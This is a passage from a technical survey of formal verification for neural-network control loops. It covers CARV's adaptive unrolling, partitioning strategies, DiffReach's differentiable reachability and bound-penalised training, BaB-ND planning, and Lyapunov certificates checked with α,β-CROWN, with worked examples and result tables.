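The paper gives slightly different times for CARV elsewhere, with 13 seconds for the robot in a figure caption and 3.7 seconds for the double integrator in the text. CARV's small lead over the schedule on the robot therefore means little. It is more important that CARV completed the proof, and did so with about a sixtieth of the time and a fortieth of the memory that partitioning needed.

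### How CARV decides what to refine

CARV moves forward through time and treats each step as follows:

1. It computes a one-step box from the previous set.
2. If the box contains no unsafe state, CARV keeps it and moves on.
3. If the box does contain one, CARV looks back for sets that it has already refined by unrolling, up to a maximum number of steps. It recomputes the current box with an unrolled bound from the latest of these, and tries earlier ones if the overlap remains.
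4. If that range holds no refined set, or if none of the refined sets removes the overlap, CARV builds a chain of unrolled bounds from the initial set. Each link has the maximum length, except the first, which covers the remainder.
5. If the box at the end of the chain still overlaps the unsafe states, CARV stops and reports that it could not prove safety.

On the robot, one-step boxes were tight enough to avoid the obstacles until about step 35, when one touched the second obstacle. CARV had not refined any set by then, so it built a chain of unrolled sets. If the conflict is at exactly step 35 and each unrolling covers at most 10 steps, these sets are at steps 5, 15, 25 and 35. The chain passes through three intermediate boxes instead of 34, which greatly reduces the wrapping effect. The next one-step box starts from the refined set at step 35, so it is tighter too.

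The third rule allows unrolling only from refined sets because any error in the starting set carries over into the unrolled bound. Unrolling from the one-step box at step 25 would carry over the error from all 25 steps before it.

### Choosing the maximum length

Rober and How varied the maximum length from 6 to 24 steps and set the schedule's interval to match. Both methods failed at 6 and 7 steps, because such short stretches left too much of the wrapping effect, and both succeeded at 8. At every longer setting they tried, CARV succeeded and the schedule failed. A longer interval leaves more one-step boxes between the unrolled sets, and a loose box can fall beside an obstacle. CARV instead puts its unrolled set at the step where the conflict occurs.

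They suspect that if one maximum works, every larger one does too, but they have not proved it. The theorem that unrolling never loosens a separable verifier's bounds covers only some cases. For a conflict at step 35, a maximum of 10 puts intermediate boxes at steps 5, 15 and 25. The theorem covers raising the maximum to 20, which keeps only the box at step 15, but not raising it to 12, which moves the boxes to steps 11 and 23. CROWN's default slopes can also break the guarantee.

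A further test enlarged both obstacles to see how much room each proof had to spare:

| Method | Largest increase in radius with a proof |
|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, every 8 steps | Below 0.002 |
| Partitioning, 648 pieces | 0.11 |
| CARV, at most 10 steps | 0.20 |
| CARV, at most 24 steps | 0.29 |

The schedule's one success was therefore very narrow. According to Rober and How, no method that encloses the states in boxes can get past 0.33. A verifier could avoid this limit by computing the squared distance from an obstacle's centre within the graph and bounding it directly, although relaxing the squares would introduce some error. *OVERT* describes a similar option that skips computing a box for the final step and checks directly whether any trajectory enters the unsafe set.

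### What CARV gives up

CARV saves time by leaving most of its boxes loose. The boxes before step 35 are tight enough to prove that the robot misses these two obstacles, but too loose to show closely where it goes. If someone moves an obstacle or adds a third, an old box may overlap it, and CARV has to run again. The partitioned sets took 58 times as long to compute, but a user can check them against any obstacle afterwards. They also give tighter bounds on other quantities, such as how far apart two runs of the robot can be at step 30.

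The running time also depends on the constraint. CARV is fastest when the robot passes well clear of everything. It took longer in the tests with 6 and 7 steps because it tried every available refinement before failing.

*TTT* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) offers an alternative that requires no constraint, for users who need the sets themselves. Its algorithm schedules unrolled bounds within a given time budget. It reached about the same error as the paper's baseline in 20 to 70 per cent less time.

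### Where to cut the initial set

Uniform partitioning looks much better on a small problem with a short horizon. Everett and colleagues tested it on their double integrator over five steps. Without partitioning, CROWN bounds kept as functions of the state had an error of 1,590 and took 0.017 seconds. With 16 pieces, the error fell to 34 and the time rose to 0.26 seconds. Reach-SDP, an earlier method that solves semidefinite programs, had an error of 207 and took 43 seconds without partitioning. With the same 16 pieces, its error fell to 12, but it took 670 seconds.

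Computing time grows in proportion to the number of pieces. For a quadrotor with six state variables, using 16 pieces raised it from 0.11 to 1.7 seconds. But 16 pieces are few in six dimensions, since halving every variable once gives 64.

Everett and colleagues therefore also adapted a greedy, simulation-guided method. It simulates a random sample of initial states and draws a box around the sampled states at each step. It then repeatedly selects the piece whose computed set extends furthest beyond these boxes, halves it, and bounds both halves. It stops splitting a piece once all of that piece's computed sets lie inside the boxes. The plots show the computed sets tightening around the samples, but the paper gives no error figures to compare with the uniform grid.

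Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, made that comparison on a double integrator with a slightly larger controller. They measured the area of the final set after five steps, with a coarse and a fine setting for each method:

| Method | Coarse: area and time | Fine: area and time |
|---|---|---|
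| Uniform grid | 0.15 in 0.21 s | 0.010 in 3.15 s |
| Simulation-guided | 0.53 in 0.91 s | 0.088 in 2.16 s |
| Contraction-guided | 0.10 in 0.08 s | 0.0075 in 0.83 s |

The simulation-guided cuts did worse than the uniform grid on this measure. One likely reason is that the method works on the outer edges of the sampled box and leaves pieces inside it alone, however loose they are. That tightens the overall box but does less to reduce the area of the union.

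The contraction-guided method of Harapanahalli and colleagues uses the growth of the boxes, instead of samples, to decide when to cut a piece. At each control step, it follows a piece for a fraction of the step and predicts how wide its box will be at the end of the step. If the predicted width exceeds a limit, the method returns to the start of the step and halves the piece along every state variable. It can therefore cut at any time during the run, where the boxes are expanding.

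It also reduces the computation spent on the controller, which is usually most of the total. Only the larger pieces get their own CROWN bounds from auto_LiRPA, and smaller pieces reuse the linear bounds of the piece they came from. Harapanahalli and colleagues prove that the error in a box after time t is at most the initial error times e^(ct), plus terms for disturbances and for how loose the controller's bounds are, where c bounds the rate at which the boxes expand. Cutting a piece without bounding the controller again still reduces the initial error and takes little computation.

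The gains were smaller on a vehicle with four state variables and a controller with two layers of 100 ReLUs. Compared with cutting only the initial set, the adaptive method reduced the time from 4.3 to 3.3 seconds and the volume of the final box from 0.80 to 0.79.

### Cuts at more than one time

Backward analysis shows more clearly why the timing of cuts matters. It starts from a target set, such as the states in collision, and computes which earlier states could lead there. Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022) found in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* that cutting only the set of possible previous states eventually stops helping. The cuts tighten the controller's relaxation at the current step, but the relaxations at the steps closer to the target must still cover their whole sets.

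Cutting the target set as well keeps those sets small. On the double integrator, cutting the set of previous states into 144 pieces left an error that further cuts could not reduce. Cutting the target into 16 pieces, and the set of previous states for each into nine, also gave 144 pieces in total but brought the error close to zero. Rober and colleagues report that combining both kinds of cut gives almost ten times less error than either alone for the same computing time.

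Unrolling also applies to backward analysis. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) first computes one-step sets backward from the target, then uses them as the domains of a tighter problem over several steps.

In forward analysis, CLIPPER, the verifier of Akinwande and colleagues, uses one-step boxes until a check fails, then computes an unrolled bound for the set that failed, as CARV does. If that bound is still too loose, CLIPPER can also cut the state at an intermediate step. It then has to recompute the ranges for the rest of the run separately for each part, because the old ranges cover more states than necessary.

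Akinwande and colleagues compared cutting only the initial set with also cutting at later steps, using two plants given by equations and allowing 96 subproblems in each case. Cutting at later steps as well made the final set 1.4 times smaller for a unicycle and took 25 per cent longer. For a spacecraft-style attitude control problem with six state variables, it made the final set 1.7 times smaller and took 15 per cent longer.

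## Learned models of pushing and flight: bounds fast enough for planning

CARV took 9.3 seconds to prove the ground robot safe, which is fast enough for a check before the robot is switched on. A planner running on the robot has far less time because it replans several times a second. Each time, it simulates many candidate action sequences on a dynamics network, picks the best one and executes its first few actions. It needs a reachable set for every candidate to reject sequences that become dangerous when the measured state is slightly wrong.

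Shen and Chou built the tool DiffReach for this purpose in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026). They wrote it in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code for graphics processors and computes gradients automatically. The plant and the controller can each be equations or a network. They tested it mainly on a robot that uses a cylinder to push a T-shaped block, and on a quadrotor.

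Both systems have two levels. At the upper level, the planner uses a discrete-time dynamics network and treats the planned actions as fixed numbers. At the lower level, a controller network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons follows the plan in continuous time. The lower-level plant model for the pushing task is also a network of that size, so both the controller and the plant model are learned. For the quadrotor, it is a set of equations with 12 state variables.

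### Carrying a linear form between steps

Between time steps, DiffReach keeps more information than a box does, but it does not unroll the loop. It describes the state at each step as

x = c + Az + r,

where z is the initial state, rescaled so that each coordinate lies between −1 and 1, and r is an unknown error in a box I. At the start, c is the centre of the initial box, A has the half-widths on its diagonal, and r is zero. This is the simplest kind of Taylor model, a polynomial plus an interval that covers the error.

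To compute the next step, DiffReach places this form in front of the dynamics network f and runs CROWN on f(c + Az + r), with z and r as separate inputs, which gives bounds linear in both. The coefficients of z become the new matrix A. The new interval I covers the terms in r and the gap between the lower and upper bounds. DiffReach also computes a box for the user at each step, but the next step starts from the linear form.

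This removes the wrapping effect for the initial set. For the plant that rotates every state by 45 degrees, each step multiplies A by the rotation matrix, and r stays zero. After eight steps, A equals its initial value and the box is exact.

The interval has no such protection. If an earlier relaxation has left an error of up to 0.01 in each coordinate, every 45-degree turn multiplies that limit by √2, and after eight turns it is 0.16. Wrapping therefore still affects DiffReach, but only in the accumulated relaxation error. For continuous-time systems, DiffReach slows this growth by keeping a short record of recent errors in symbolic form.

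When the loop contains a controller network, DiffReach first runs CROWN on the controller to get the control input as a second linear form in the same z, then passes both forms to the plant model. DiffReach never joins the two networks into one graph, but the plant model still receives the state and the control input as functions of the same initial state. Shen and Chou contrast this with earlier tools that convert the state to intervals before running CROWN on the controller.

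### One slope for both bounds

CROWN normally returns a lower and an upper bound with different coefficients. The linear form has only one matrix, so DiffReach makes the two bounds share their coefficients. A simple way to do this, used in Fast-Lin, is to give both lines on an unstable ReLU with input range l to u the slope u/(u − l). The backward pass then multiplies by the same slope whatever the sign of the coefficient, so the two bounds differ only in their constants.

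Because they share a slope, the two lines are −lu/(u − l) apart everywhere, whereas CROWN's usual lines meet at one end of the range. For a range of −1 to 1, the gap is 0.5, the same as the average under CROWN's usual rule. For a range of −1 to 10, it is 0.91, while CROWN's average is still 0.5. Compared with CROWN's usual rule, the shared slope therefore loosens the bounds most for neurons that are almost always on or almost always off.

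In the hand-worked loop, x lies between −1 and 2, so the shared slope for the controller's neuron is 2/3, and u equals −(2/3)x plus an error between −2/3 and 0. The input of the neuron in the dynamics network, x + u, then ranges from −1 to 2/3. Relaxing that neuron with its shared slope of 0.4 gives

x/15 − 17/15 ≤ next x ≤ x/15 + 1/5.

| Method | Bounds on next x | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | [−1, 0] | 1 |
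| CROWN on the joined graph | [−1, 0.5] | 1.5 |
| Linear forms with shared slopes | [−1.2, 0.33] | 1.53 |
| Control input reduced to a range | [−4, 3] | 7 |

Linear forms thus keep almost all the benefit of the joined graph. The remaining looseness comes from the intermediate bound. Using a slope of 1 in that bound would have proved the neuron in the dynamics network inactive, and the shared slope of 2/3 in the final bound would then have given the exact range.

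In return, the shared slope gives each state a single linear expression that the next step can use. Unrolled forward propagation has no such expression, so it can use two different values for the same state in one calculation. In the linear form, the error r is a single input to the next step, so CROWN adds up the coefficients of r before computing the minimum and maximum.

The proof in the paper's appendix mistakenly uses the same constant in the lower and upper bounds, so the new interval covers only the terms in r and omits the gap between the bounds. An implementation that followed this proof would shrink the enclosure to a single line in the first step of the hand-worked loop, where r is zero. The main text defines the interval correctly, and adding the gap repairs the proof.

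### Ten steps against joint CROWN

Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with CROWN applied jointly over 10 time steps. The dynamics network had three hidden layers of 96 neurons with random, untrained weights. They bounded 128 random initial sets on one graphics card. Joint CROWN gave slightly tighter sets, but DiffReach was about 100 times faster.

Some of this speed comes from the algorithm. Ten unrolled steps contain 40 weight layers. Joint CROWN carries the bounds for each layer back to the initial state, which takes 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 passes through a layer. DiffReach carries them back only to the start of the current step, which takes 10 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 100 passes. This is about 8 times fewer, or about 32 times fewer if the joint analysis recomputes its intermediate bounds for each of the ten sets. If we count only multiplications between two 96-neuron layers, the ratios rise to about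 28 and 105. But a graphics processor multiplies matrices this small so quickly that the number of successive operations may matter more than the amount of arithmetic.

Shen and Chou credit the speed to their JAX code, which keeps every tensor the same shape from step to step so that JAX can compile the computation and run many initial sets at once. The joint baseline also ran in JAX. The main JAX library for such bounds is Google DeepMind's jax_verify. Harapanahalli and colleagues, in *immrax* (2024), describe it as awkward to compile and batch because users have to convert its bound objects by hand at the input and output of every function. DiffReach itself uses jax_verify for its one-step bounds.

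Shen and Chou don't report a run that separates the two causes, so the algorithm could account for anything from under a tenth of the speed-up to all of it. The test also doesn't show how DiffReach compares with auto_LiRPA, which runs in PyTorch. Finally, the test used random weights, and a network that has learned real dynamics may amplify relaxation errors more, which would widen the gap in tightness.

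For continuous time, they compared DiffReach with the immrax toolbox on the quadrotor's equations. immrax propagates intervals and was slightly faster, but its sets were much looser, and up to 95 per cent of them grew until the numbers overflowed. Its bounds stayed loose even when they split each initial set into 64 pieces.

### Splits and gradient steps

Because DiffReach processes many sets at once and provides gradients, it can refine its bounds in two ways:

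| Method | Volume | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 91.94 | 0.0021 s |
| Input splitting, 8 pieces | 27.56 | 0.0048 s |
| 20 gradient steps | 18.18 | 0.1084 s |

Splitting made the volume 3.3 times smaller and took 2.3 times as long. Processing eight pieces one after another would take eight times as long. The volume is the product of the widths of all state variables, so it exaggerates the improvement. With five variables, as in the pushing task, a volume 3.3 times smaller means the widths shrink by about 21 per cent on average.

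The gradient steps made the volume 5.1 times smaller but took 52 times as long. Neither the main text nor the appendix specifies what the steps optimize. They may optimize the slopes of the relaxations, as in α-CROWN, in which case 18.18 would be a tighter bound on the same reachable set. The only gradient refinement the paper describes in detail is the planner's, which adjusts the planned actions to make the reachable set smaller. If the table refers to that refinement, 18.18 is the volume for a different plan and is not directly comparable with the result from splitting.

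### Larger systems and longer horizons

Two larger tests use a swarm of six quadrotors and a robot arm. The paper doesn't describe a learned model for either, and the swarm's 72 state variables are the 12 from the quadrotor equations, repeated for each quadrotor. The tests therefore show how linear forms scale rather than how well CROWN bounds a large network.

The quadrotors fly in six directions while spring-like forces pull them towards the swarm's centre. Over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, DiffReach's position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those of 100,000 simulated runs. DiffReach took 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor and 0.20 seconds for all six, while the simulations took 0.26 and 2.25 seconds. The 1.37 ratio probably overstates how loose the bounds are, because even 100,000 samples rarely come near the corners of a box with dozens of dimensions.

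The arm moves in a plane and has 10 joints and 40 state variables. The initial joint velocities are uncertain by 0.1 radians per second, and the run covers 100 steps of 0.01 seconds. The results for the position of the arm's tip were:

| Method | Width in x | Width in y | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 simulations | 0.480 | 0.626 | 1.09 s |
| DiffReach, no splits | 0.841 | 1.226 | 0.05 s |
| DiffReach, 64 pieces | 0.812 | 0.976 | 0.12 s |
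| DiffReach, 512 pieces | 0.735 | 0.900 | 0.39 s |

With 512 pieces, the ranges were still about 1.5 times as wide as the sampled ones. Halving the range of each joint velocity once would take 1,024 pieces, so the number of pieces grows exponentially, as it does in other high-dimensional systems.

Longer runs expose a larger weakness. Shen and Chou extended the quadrotor runs to five times their original length and compared the computed volumes with sampled ones:

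| Median ratio to the sampled volume | Original length | 3 times | 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's dynamics network | 1.32 | 1.88 | 1.89 |
| Controller network with plant equations | 1.86 | 3.83 | 18.62 |
| The same with 8 splits | 1.92 | 3.83 | 6.24 |

The planner's network is easy to bound because its state is only the quadrotor's position and its actions are velocity commands, so each step does little more than add a displacement. The loop with the full flight equations is much harder. The computed sets became infinitely large in 42 per cent of the runs, and splitting the ranges of roll, pitch and yaw reduced this to 24 per cent. The ratios in the table exclude those runs, so they understate the problem.

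A likely cause is the same problem that made α,β-CROWN fail in the taxiing study. The equations for the angles contain the tangent of the pitch angle and divide by its cosine, so no finite bound exists once the computed range of the pitch includes 90 degrees.

### Training a model to be easy to bound

Two networks can compute the same function and have very different bounds. For x between −1 and 2, CROWN's bounds on the identity made of two ReLUs were [−2, 2]. ReLU(x + 1) − 1 also equals x on that range, but its only neuron is always on, so CROWN's bounds are exactly [−1, 2]. A training loss that measures only prediction error on that range has the same value for both networks, so it doesn't favor the one with tighter bounds.

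DiffReach can supply a reason, because its bounds are differentiable with respect to the network's weights. Shen and Chou train the dynamics network to minimize

prediction error + λ · log(1 + V),

where V adds up the widths of the computed boxes over all steps and state variables, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The logarithm keeps a few huge sets from dominating the gradients. Long horizons would produce such sets early in training, so the procedure starts with one-step predictions and gradually lengthens the horizon. Over the same period it shrinks the initial boxes to their intended size. The same penalty works for controllers, with an error term that measures how well the controller follows its reference.

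In tests on 1,000 random initial sets, the penalty made the reachable sets much tighter in both tasks, for dynamics networks and controllers, and reduced accuracy only slightly. Shen and Chou plot these effects but give no overall percentages.

The penalty applies to both looseness in the bounds and real spread in the states. For a controller, reducing either is useful, since a controller that draws neighbouring states together makes the real system more predictable. Changing a dynamics network, however, does not change the plant, so if training makes the network less sensitive to its input than the plant is, the sets become smaller but misleading. Shen and Chou simulated 64 starting states from each initial set with the true dynamics and drew a box around the results. The sets from penalized models were much closer in volume to these boxes than the sets from ordinary models were. This check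 can catch a set that is too small, but with so few samples it can also miss one.

Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, 2025) isolated the effect on bounds more clearly. They trained only the controller, with plants given by equations, and computed the reachable sets with step-by-step CROWN. For a unicycle model, they trained one controller with a weight of 4 on the volume penalty and another with a weight of 0.05. Simulated runs with the two controllers were almost identical, but the bounds for the first were much tighter, so most of the difference came from how easily CROWN could bound each controller.

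When a controller is trained this way, bounds that take little compute can be enough for a proof. In another test, a unicycle had to pass two obstacles on its way to a goal. The controller had hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 ReLUs, and the loss also penalized overlap with the obstacles. After training, plain step-by-step boxes avoided both obstacles for all 24 steps. A linear controller trained by the same method avoided the obstacles in simulation, but its boxes did not. Chaudhury and colleagues also trained a controller for a quadrotor model with six state variables, and its boxes avoided two obstacles for 20 steps. They expect such training to reduce the need for partitioning but have not tested this.

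Penalties alone do not guarantee that the constraints hold, because the optimizer can violate a constraint to improve other terms in the objective. The user still has to compute the bounds for the finished controller and check them.

### Planning with reachable sets

DiffReach's planner samples action sequences and scores each one by its ordinary cost plus a penalty if the reachable sets are too large or touch an unsafe region. In the final round, it refines the best sequence with gradient steps. On a real robot arm pushing the T-shaped block, it replanned about 10 times a second, or 5 times with the gradient refinement.

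Shen and Chou compared three combinations in simulation: their planner with penalized models, an ordinary planner with the same models, and an ordinary planner with ordinary models. With small disturbances or none, all three succeeded about equally often. With large disturbances, their planner with penalized models did best, while the ordinary planner with ordinary models failed much more often, especially on the quadrotor. In one failed pushing run, the ordinary planner moved the cylinder so close to the block that the two touched by accident, and it could not recover. The comparison omits the new planner with ordinary models, so it does not show how well the planner would do without the penalty in training. The hardware test was a demonstration without success rates.

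Because the planned actions are fixed numbers, the planner's sets describe what would happen if the robot carried out the whole plan without measuring the state again. In practice, the robot measures the state and replans after a few actions, which can correct deviations that the sets include. The sets also describe the learned model's behavior, and the real block may move differently.

### Bounding over actions instead of states

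*BAB-ND* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a planner that starts from one known state and lets the actions vary, whereas DiffReach fixes the actions and bounds the states. The planner unrolls the dynamics network over the planning horizon and adds up the cost of every step, such as the distance from the target and penalties for hitting obstacles. The resulting graph has the action sequence as its input and the total cost as its single output. A pushing action is a movement in two dimensions, so a 20-step plan has 40 input variables.

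The aim is to find a sequence with a low cost, and BaB-ND uses branch and bound to narrow the search:

1. It samples action sequences in each box and records the lowest cost found.
2. It estimates a lower bound on the cost in each box.
3. It discards boxes whose lower bound exceeds the best cost found so far, since they should contain nothing better.
4. It halves the most promising remaining boxes and repeats the process.

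A verifier has to process every box eventually, so the order matters less. BaB-ND may run out of time, so it starts with the most promising boxes. It picks some because sampling found good action sequences there, and others at random, favoring those with low bounds. It then splits each chosen box in half along one action variable, preferring a variable that has a wide range and divides the best samples unevenly between the two halves. If nearly all of those samples lie in one half, the planner may be able to discard the other.

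### Sampled ranges and an early stop

Plain CROWN works badly on this graph. The pushing model has four hidden layers, so 20 steps make 80. The relaxation errors accumulate until the lower bounds are too low to exclude anything, and computing all the intermediate bounds recursively takes too long. Shen and colleagues made two changes:

- They take the intermediate bounds from the samples. The range of a neuron's input is simply the smallest and largest value that occurred while the planner was sampling that box.
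- They stop the backward pass at chosen nodes before it reaches the actions, and concretize there with the sampled ranges.

The computing time then grows at most linearly with the number of layers, rather than quadratically. Stopping early amounts to replacing the stopping nodes with a box, which would be sound if the sampled ranges were, but they are not, because samples can miss extreme values. For example, suppose a ReLU's input z ranges from −1 to 3, but the samples only range from −1 to 1. The upper line is then 0.5(z + 1), which equals 2 at z = 3, below the ReLU's true output of 3.

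BaB-ND's bounds are therefore estimates, and it may discard a box that contains the best plan. Shen and colleagues accept this because they use the bounds only to guide the search. The planner computes the objective value of its final plan by running the model, so an error in a bound can make the plan worse but cannot make its predicted value wrong. Estimated bounds would be unacceptable in a safety proof.

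### How much the bounds helped

Shen and colleagues compared BaB-ND with three other ways of searching for actions. Gradient descent improves random starting sequences. The cross-entropy method (CEM), which BaB-ND also uses inside its boxes, repeatedly samples around the best sequences found so far. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages samples, giving more weight to those with low costs. For 20-step pushing plans on a model with 530,000 parameters, the average costs were:

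| Method | Without obstacles | With obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 60.63 | 60.26 |
| MPPI | 26.12 | 45.63 |
| CEM | 25.96 | 38.87 |
| BaB-ND | 25.66 | 34.70 |

BaB-ND outperformed CEM by 1 per cent without obstacles and by 11 per cent with them. The obstacles create separate routes, and a sampling method that converges on one route early may never explore the others.

Exact optimization was practical only for small problems. With a simplified cost and a 300-second limit, a mixed-integer solver found the optimum for six of 36 combinations of model size and horizon, a weaker solution for three, and no solution for the other 27.

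BaB-ND also planned for a real robot that pushed a block past obstacles, joined two L-shaped blocks, laid a rope in a slot and sorted objects. For the first two tasks, it computed one long plan in advance, and a faster MPPI controller followed that plan. BaB-ND therefore suits long plans computed once, whereas DiffReach is fast enough to replan continually.

Only part of the improvement comes from bound propagation. When Shen and colleagues replaced all lower bounds with zero, so that BaB-ND could not discard any of the search space, its average cost rose by 1 per cent for pushing and 8 per cent for sorting. In their tests on an artificial cost function with many local minima, the bounds excluded 85 per cent of the search space with 50 input variables but only 1 per cent with 300. Even with 300 variables, BaB-ND came within 1.8 of the minimum, while CEM missed it by 92. At that size, almost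 all of the advantage came from dividing the space and concentrating the samples.

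## Stability and safety certificates checked over a single step

Each further step of a reachable set takes more computation and usually loosens the bounds, but some guarantees about every future step can be proved by checking only one. In the hand-worked loop, CROWN on the joined graph proved that every state in [−1, 2] moves to a state in [−1, 0.5]. The new state is still inside the starting box, so the same bound applies at every later step and the loop never leaves [−1, 2]. Bounding the controller first gave [−4, 3], which extends outside the starting box, so that bound can't be reused for later steps.

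A set is forward invariant if the loop's state cannot leave it. Boxes often have the wrong shape for this. Suppose that at each step a plant rotates every state by 45 degrees about the origin and moves it 10 per cent closer to the origin. Every state converges to the origin, but no upright box is forward invariant, because a square turned and shrunk this way only fits in an upright box 1.27 times as wide as the original. A disc centred on the origin is forward invariant. Engineers therefore describe the set with a certificate, a function V of the state, and take all states where V is below some limit. V can be a quadratic function or another neural network.

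A Lyapunov function is a certificate of stability. It is zero at the equilibrium, the state where the loop should settle, and positive everywhere else. It also has to fall at every step:

V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x),

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, V drops below 1 per cent of its starting value within 44 steps. A safety certificate does not have to fall. It only has to stay within its limit, and every state within the limit has to be safe.

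### The graph of the decrease condition

Li and colleagues write the decrease as a single function, V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))), which has to be positive away from the equilibrium. Its graph contains the closed loop and two copies of V:

```
x ──┬────────────────────────────── V ── (+) ─┐
    │                                         ├── V(x) − V(next x)
    ├── π ── u ──┐                            │
    │            ├── f ── next x ── V ── (−) ─┘
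    └────────────┘
```

The state x now has edges into the first copy of V, the controller and the plant. If f is a residual next-state model, it also contains an identity path from x. The backward pass starts with coefficients of 1 on V(x) and −1 on V(next x), then sums the coefficients from all paths at x, as in the hand-worked loop.

A one-variable loop shows why this addition helps. Let next x = x + 0.1u with u = −x, so that next x = 0.9x, and let V = x². The true decrease in V over one step is 0.19x². On the box from 0.8 to 1, V(x) is at least 0.64 and V(next x) is at most 0.81. Both bounds are exact, but subtracting the second from the first gives −0.17, so the proof fails. This happens because V(x) reaches its bound at x = 0.8, while V(next x) reaches its bound at x = 1.

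On the joined graph, the tangent at the midpoint gives V(x) ≥ 1.8x − 0.81, and the line through the end points gives V(next x) ≤ 1.458x − 0.648. Subtracting the second bound from the first gives V(x) − V(next x) ≥ 0.342x − 0.162, which is at least 0.1116 on the box. The true minimum of V(x) − V(next x) is 0.1216.

With separate bounds, a box from l to u passes only if u is less than 1.11 times l. With the joined graph, u can be up to 1.87 times l. This determines how many boxes a verifier needs to prove the decrease for every x from 0.01 to 1:

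| Time step | V terms bounded separately | Joined graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 boxes | 8 boxes |
| 0.01 | 459 boxes | 19 boxes |

With the shorter step, V falls by only about 2 per cent per step, so the two terms are almost equal and their cancellation matters more. The joined graph also needs more boxes than before. A short step reduces both the error from a dynamics network and the decrease in V, but the error from relaxing V stays about the same.

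### Checking only inside a level set

The decrease condition rarely holds everywhere. Suppose the next state is 1.1x + u, and the controller returns u = −0.6x, clipped to the motor's limit of 0.2 in either direction. Beyond |x| = 2, the motor is too weak and the state runs away. With V = |x| and κ = 0.05, the condition holds only up to |x| = 4/3, so a check over the whole box from −3 to 3 fails, even though the controller works well near 0.

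The condition therefore has to be limited to a level set, the states where V(x) is below some number ρ. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN works on boxes, and the level set of a neural network is not a box. But "if V(x) < ρ, then V falls" means the same as "V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls", which a verifier can check over any box that contains the level set.

The level set may extend beyond this box B, where nothing has been checked. The next state must therefore also be in B. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, combined these requirements into one condition for every x in B:

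(V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and next x is in B) or V(x) ≥ ρ.

If a state in B has V below ρ, its next state is also in B and has a lower V, so the condition applies again. By induction, the state stays in this part of B and converges to the equilibrium.

Earlier methods proved that V decreases over all of B and then took the largest level set that fits inside B. Yang and colleagues illustrate the resulting loss with a two-variable version of the loop next x = 0.9x, where V is the sum of squares and B is the square from −1 to 1. Every state in the square converges, and the new condition certifies them all. The older method certifies only the largest disc inside the square, which covers 79 per cent of the area. For the same loop with six variables, it would certify 8 per cent of the volume, and with eight variables, 1.6 per cent.

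For the verifier, the condition becomes a set of outputs of one module. Leaving out the requirement that the next state is in B, the module is:

```python
class Certificate(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, loop, V, kappa, rho):
        super().__init__()
        self.loop, self.V = loop, V
        self.kappa, self.rho = kappa, rho

    def forward(self, x):
        v, v_next = self.V(x), self.V(self.loop(x))
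        return torch.cat(((1 - self.kappa) * v - v_next,
                          v - self.rho), dim=1)
```

A box passes if the lower bound on either output is positive. Otherwise, the verifier splits it. Requiring the next state to stay in B adds two inequalities per state variable, one for each side of B. Each inequality is paired with V(x) ≥ ρ in a separate property that holds if either is true. A system with six state variables has 12 of these properties plus the original one, and the verifier must prove all 13.

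### Finding the largest level set

A larger ρ certifies more states. Yang and colleagues start from an estimate made during training, multiply or divide it by a fixed factor until they have one value that passes and one that fails, and then bisect. In the motor example, with an initial estimate of 1 and a factor of 2, ρ = 1 passes and ρ = 2 fails. Bisection then tests 1.5 (fails), 1.25 (passes), 1.375 (fails) and 1.3125 (passes), approaching 4/3.

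Each test is a complete branch-and-bound run, and the tests near the limit are the hardest. For example, with ρ = 1, the box from 1.2 to 1.5 lies entirely outside the level set and passes at once. With ρ = 1.3, its left end is inside the level set and its right end violates the decrease condition, so the verifier needs three cuts to separate them. If a run times out, the search treats that ρ as a failure, so the final value is still certified but may not be the largest possible.

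### Near the equilibrium

V(x) and V(next x) both go to zero at the equilibrium, so the margin between them does too. In the loop with next x = 0.9x, the margin is 0.19 at x = 1 and 0.000019 at x = 0.01. The relaxation error shrinks with the square of the box's width, so a box a hundred times closer to the equilibrium has to be a hundred times narrower. With V = x², a box that contains the equilibrium, even on its edge, never passes the check, so plain branch and bound would keep halving it forever.

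The tutorial by Li and colleagues includes a small tolerance in its example, accepting a box if V(next x) is less than (1 − κ)·V(x) + 0.000001. With this tolerance, boxes about 0.002 wide around the equilibrium pass in the loop above. Theguarantee is slightly weaker, since the state converges to a small region instead of a point. With κ = 0.1, V eventually falls to 0.00001 or arbitrarily close to it, where |x| is about 0.003. The interface accepts only strict inequalities, so some tolerance would be necessary even with perfect bounds. For continuous-time systems, the tutorial leaves out a small inner level set and proves that every trajectory enters it in finite time.

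Yang and colleagues changed α,β-CROWN's splitting rule to favour cuts through the equilibrium, because the bounds have to be tightest there. If V has a kink there, such a cut can also make the bounds exact. Suppose V = |x| and the next state is 0.5x. On any box with 0 in its interior, the linear upper bound on |0.5x| is above zero at x = 0, so the proof fails. After a cut at exactly 0, |x| and |0.5x| are both linear on each side, and the bounds are exact. Cutting boxes at their midpoints produces a cut at 0 only if a box is centred on it.

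Yang and colleagues use two forms of V, one of which has such kinks. It is the sum of |φ(x) − φ(x*)|, where φ is a network and x* is the equilibrium, and a weighted sum of absolute values that is positive everywhere except at x*. The other form is quadratic. Both are zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere whatever the trained weights are, so the verifier doesn't have to check these properties.

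### The 2024 results

All the plants in this study are given by equations, but α,β-CROWN bounds them in the same graph as the controller and V. Yang and colleagues first verified controllers from an earlier method by Wu and colleagues, DITL, which uses a mixed-integer solver:

| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN | DITL's verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 11.3 s | 7.8 s |
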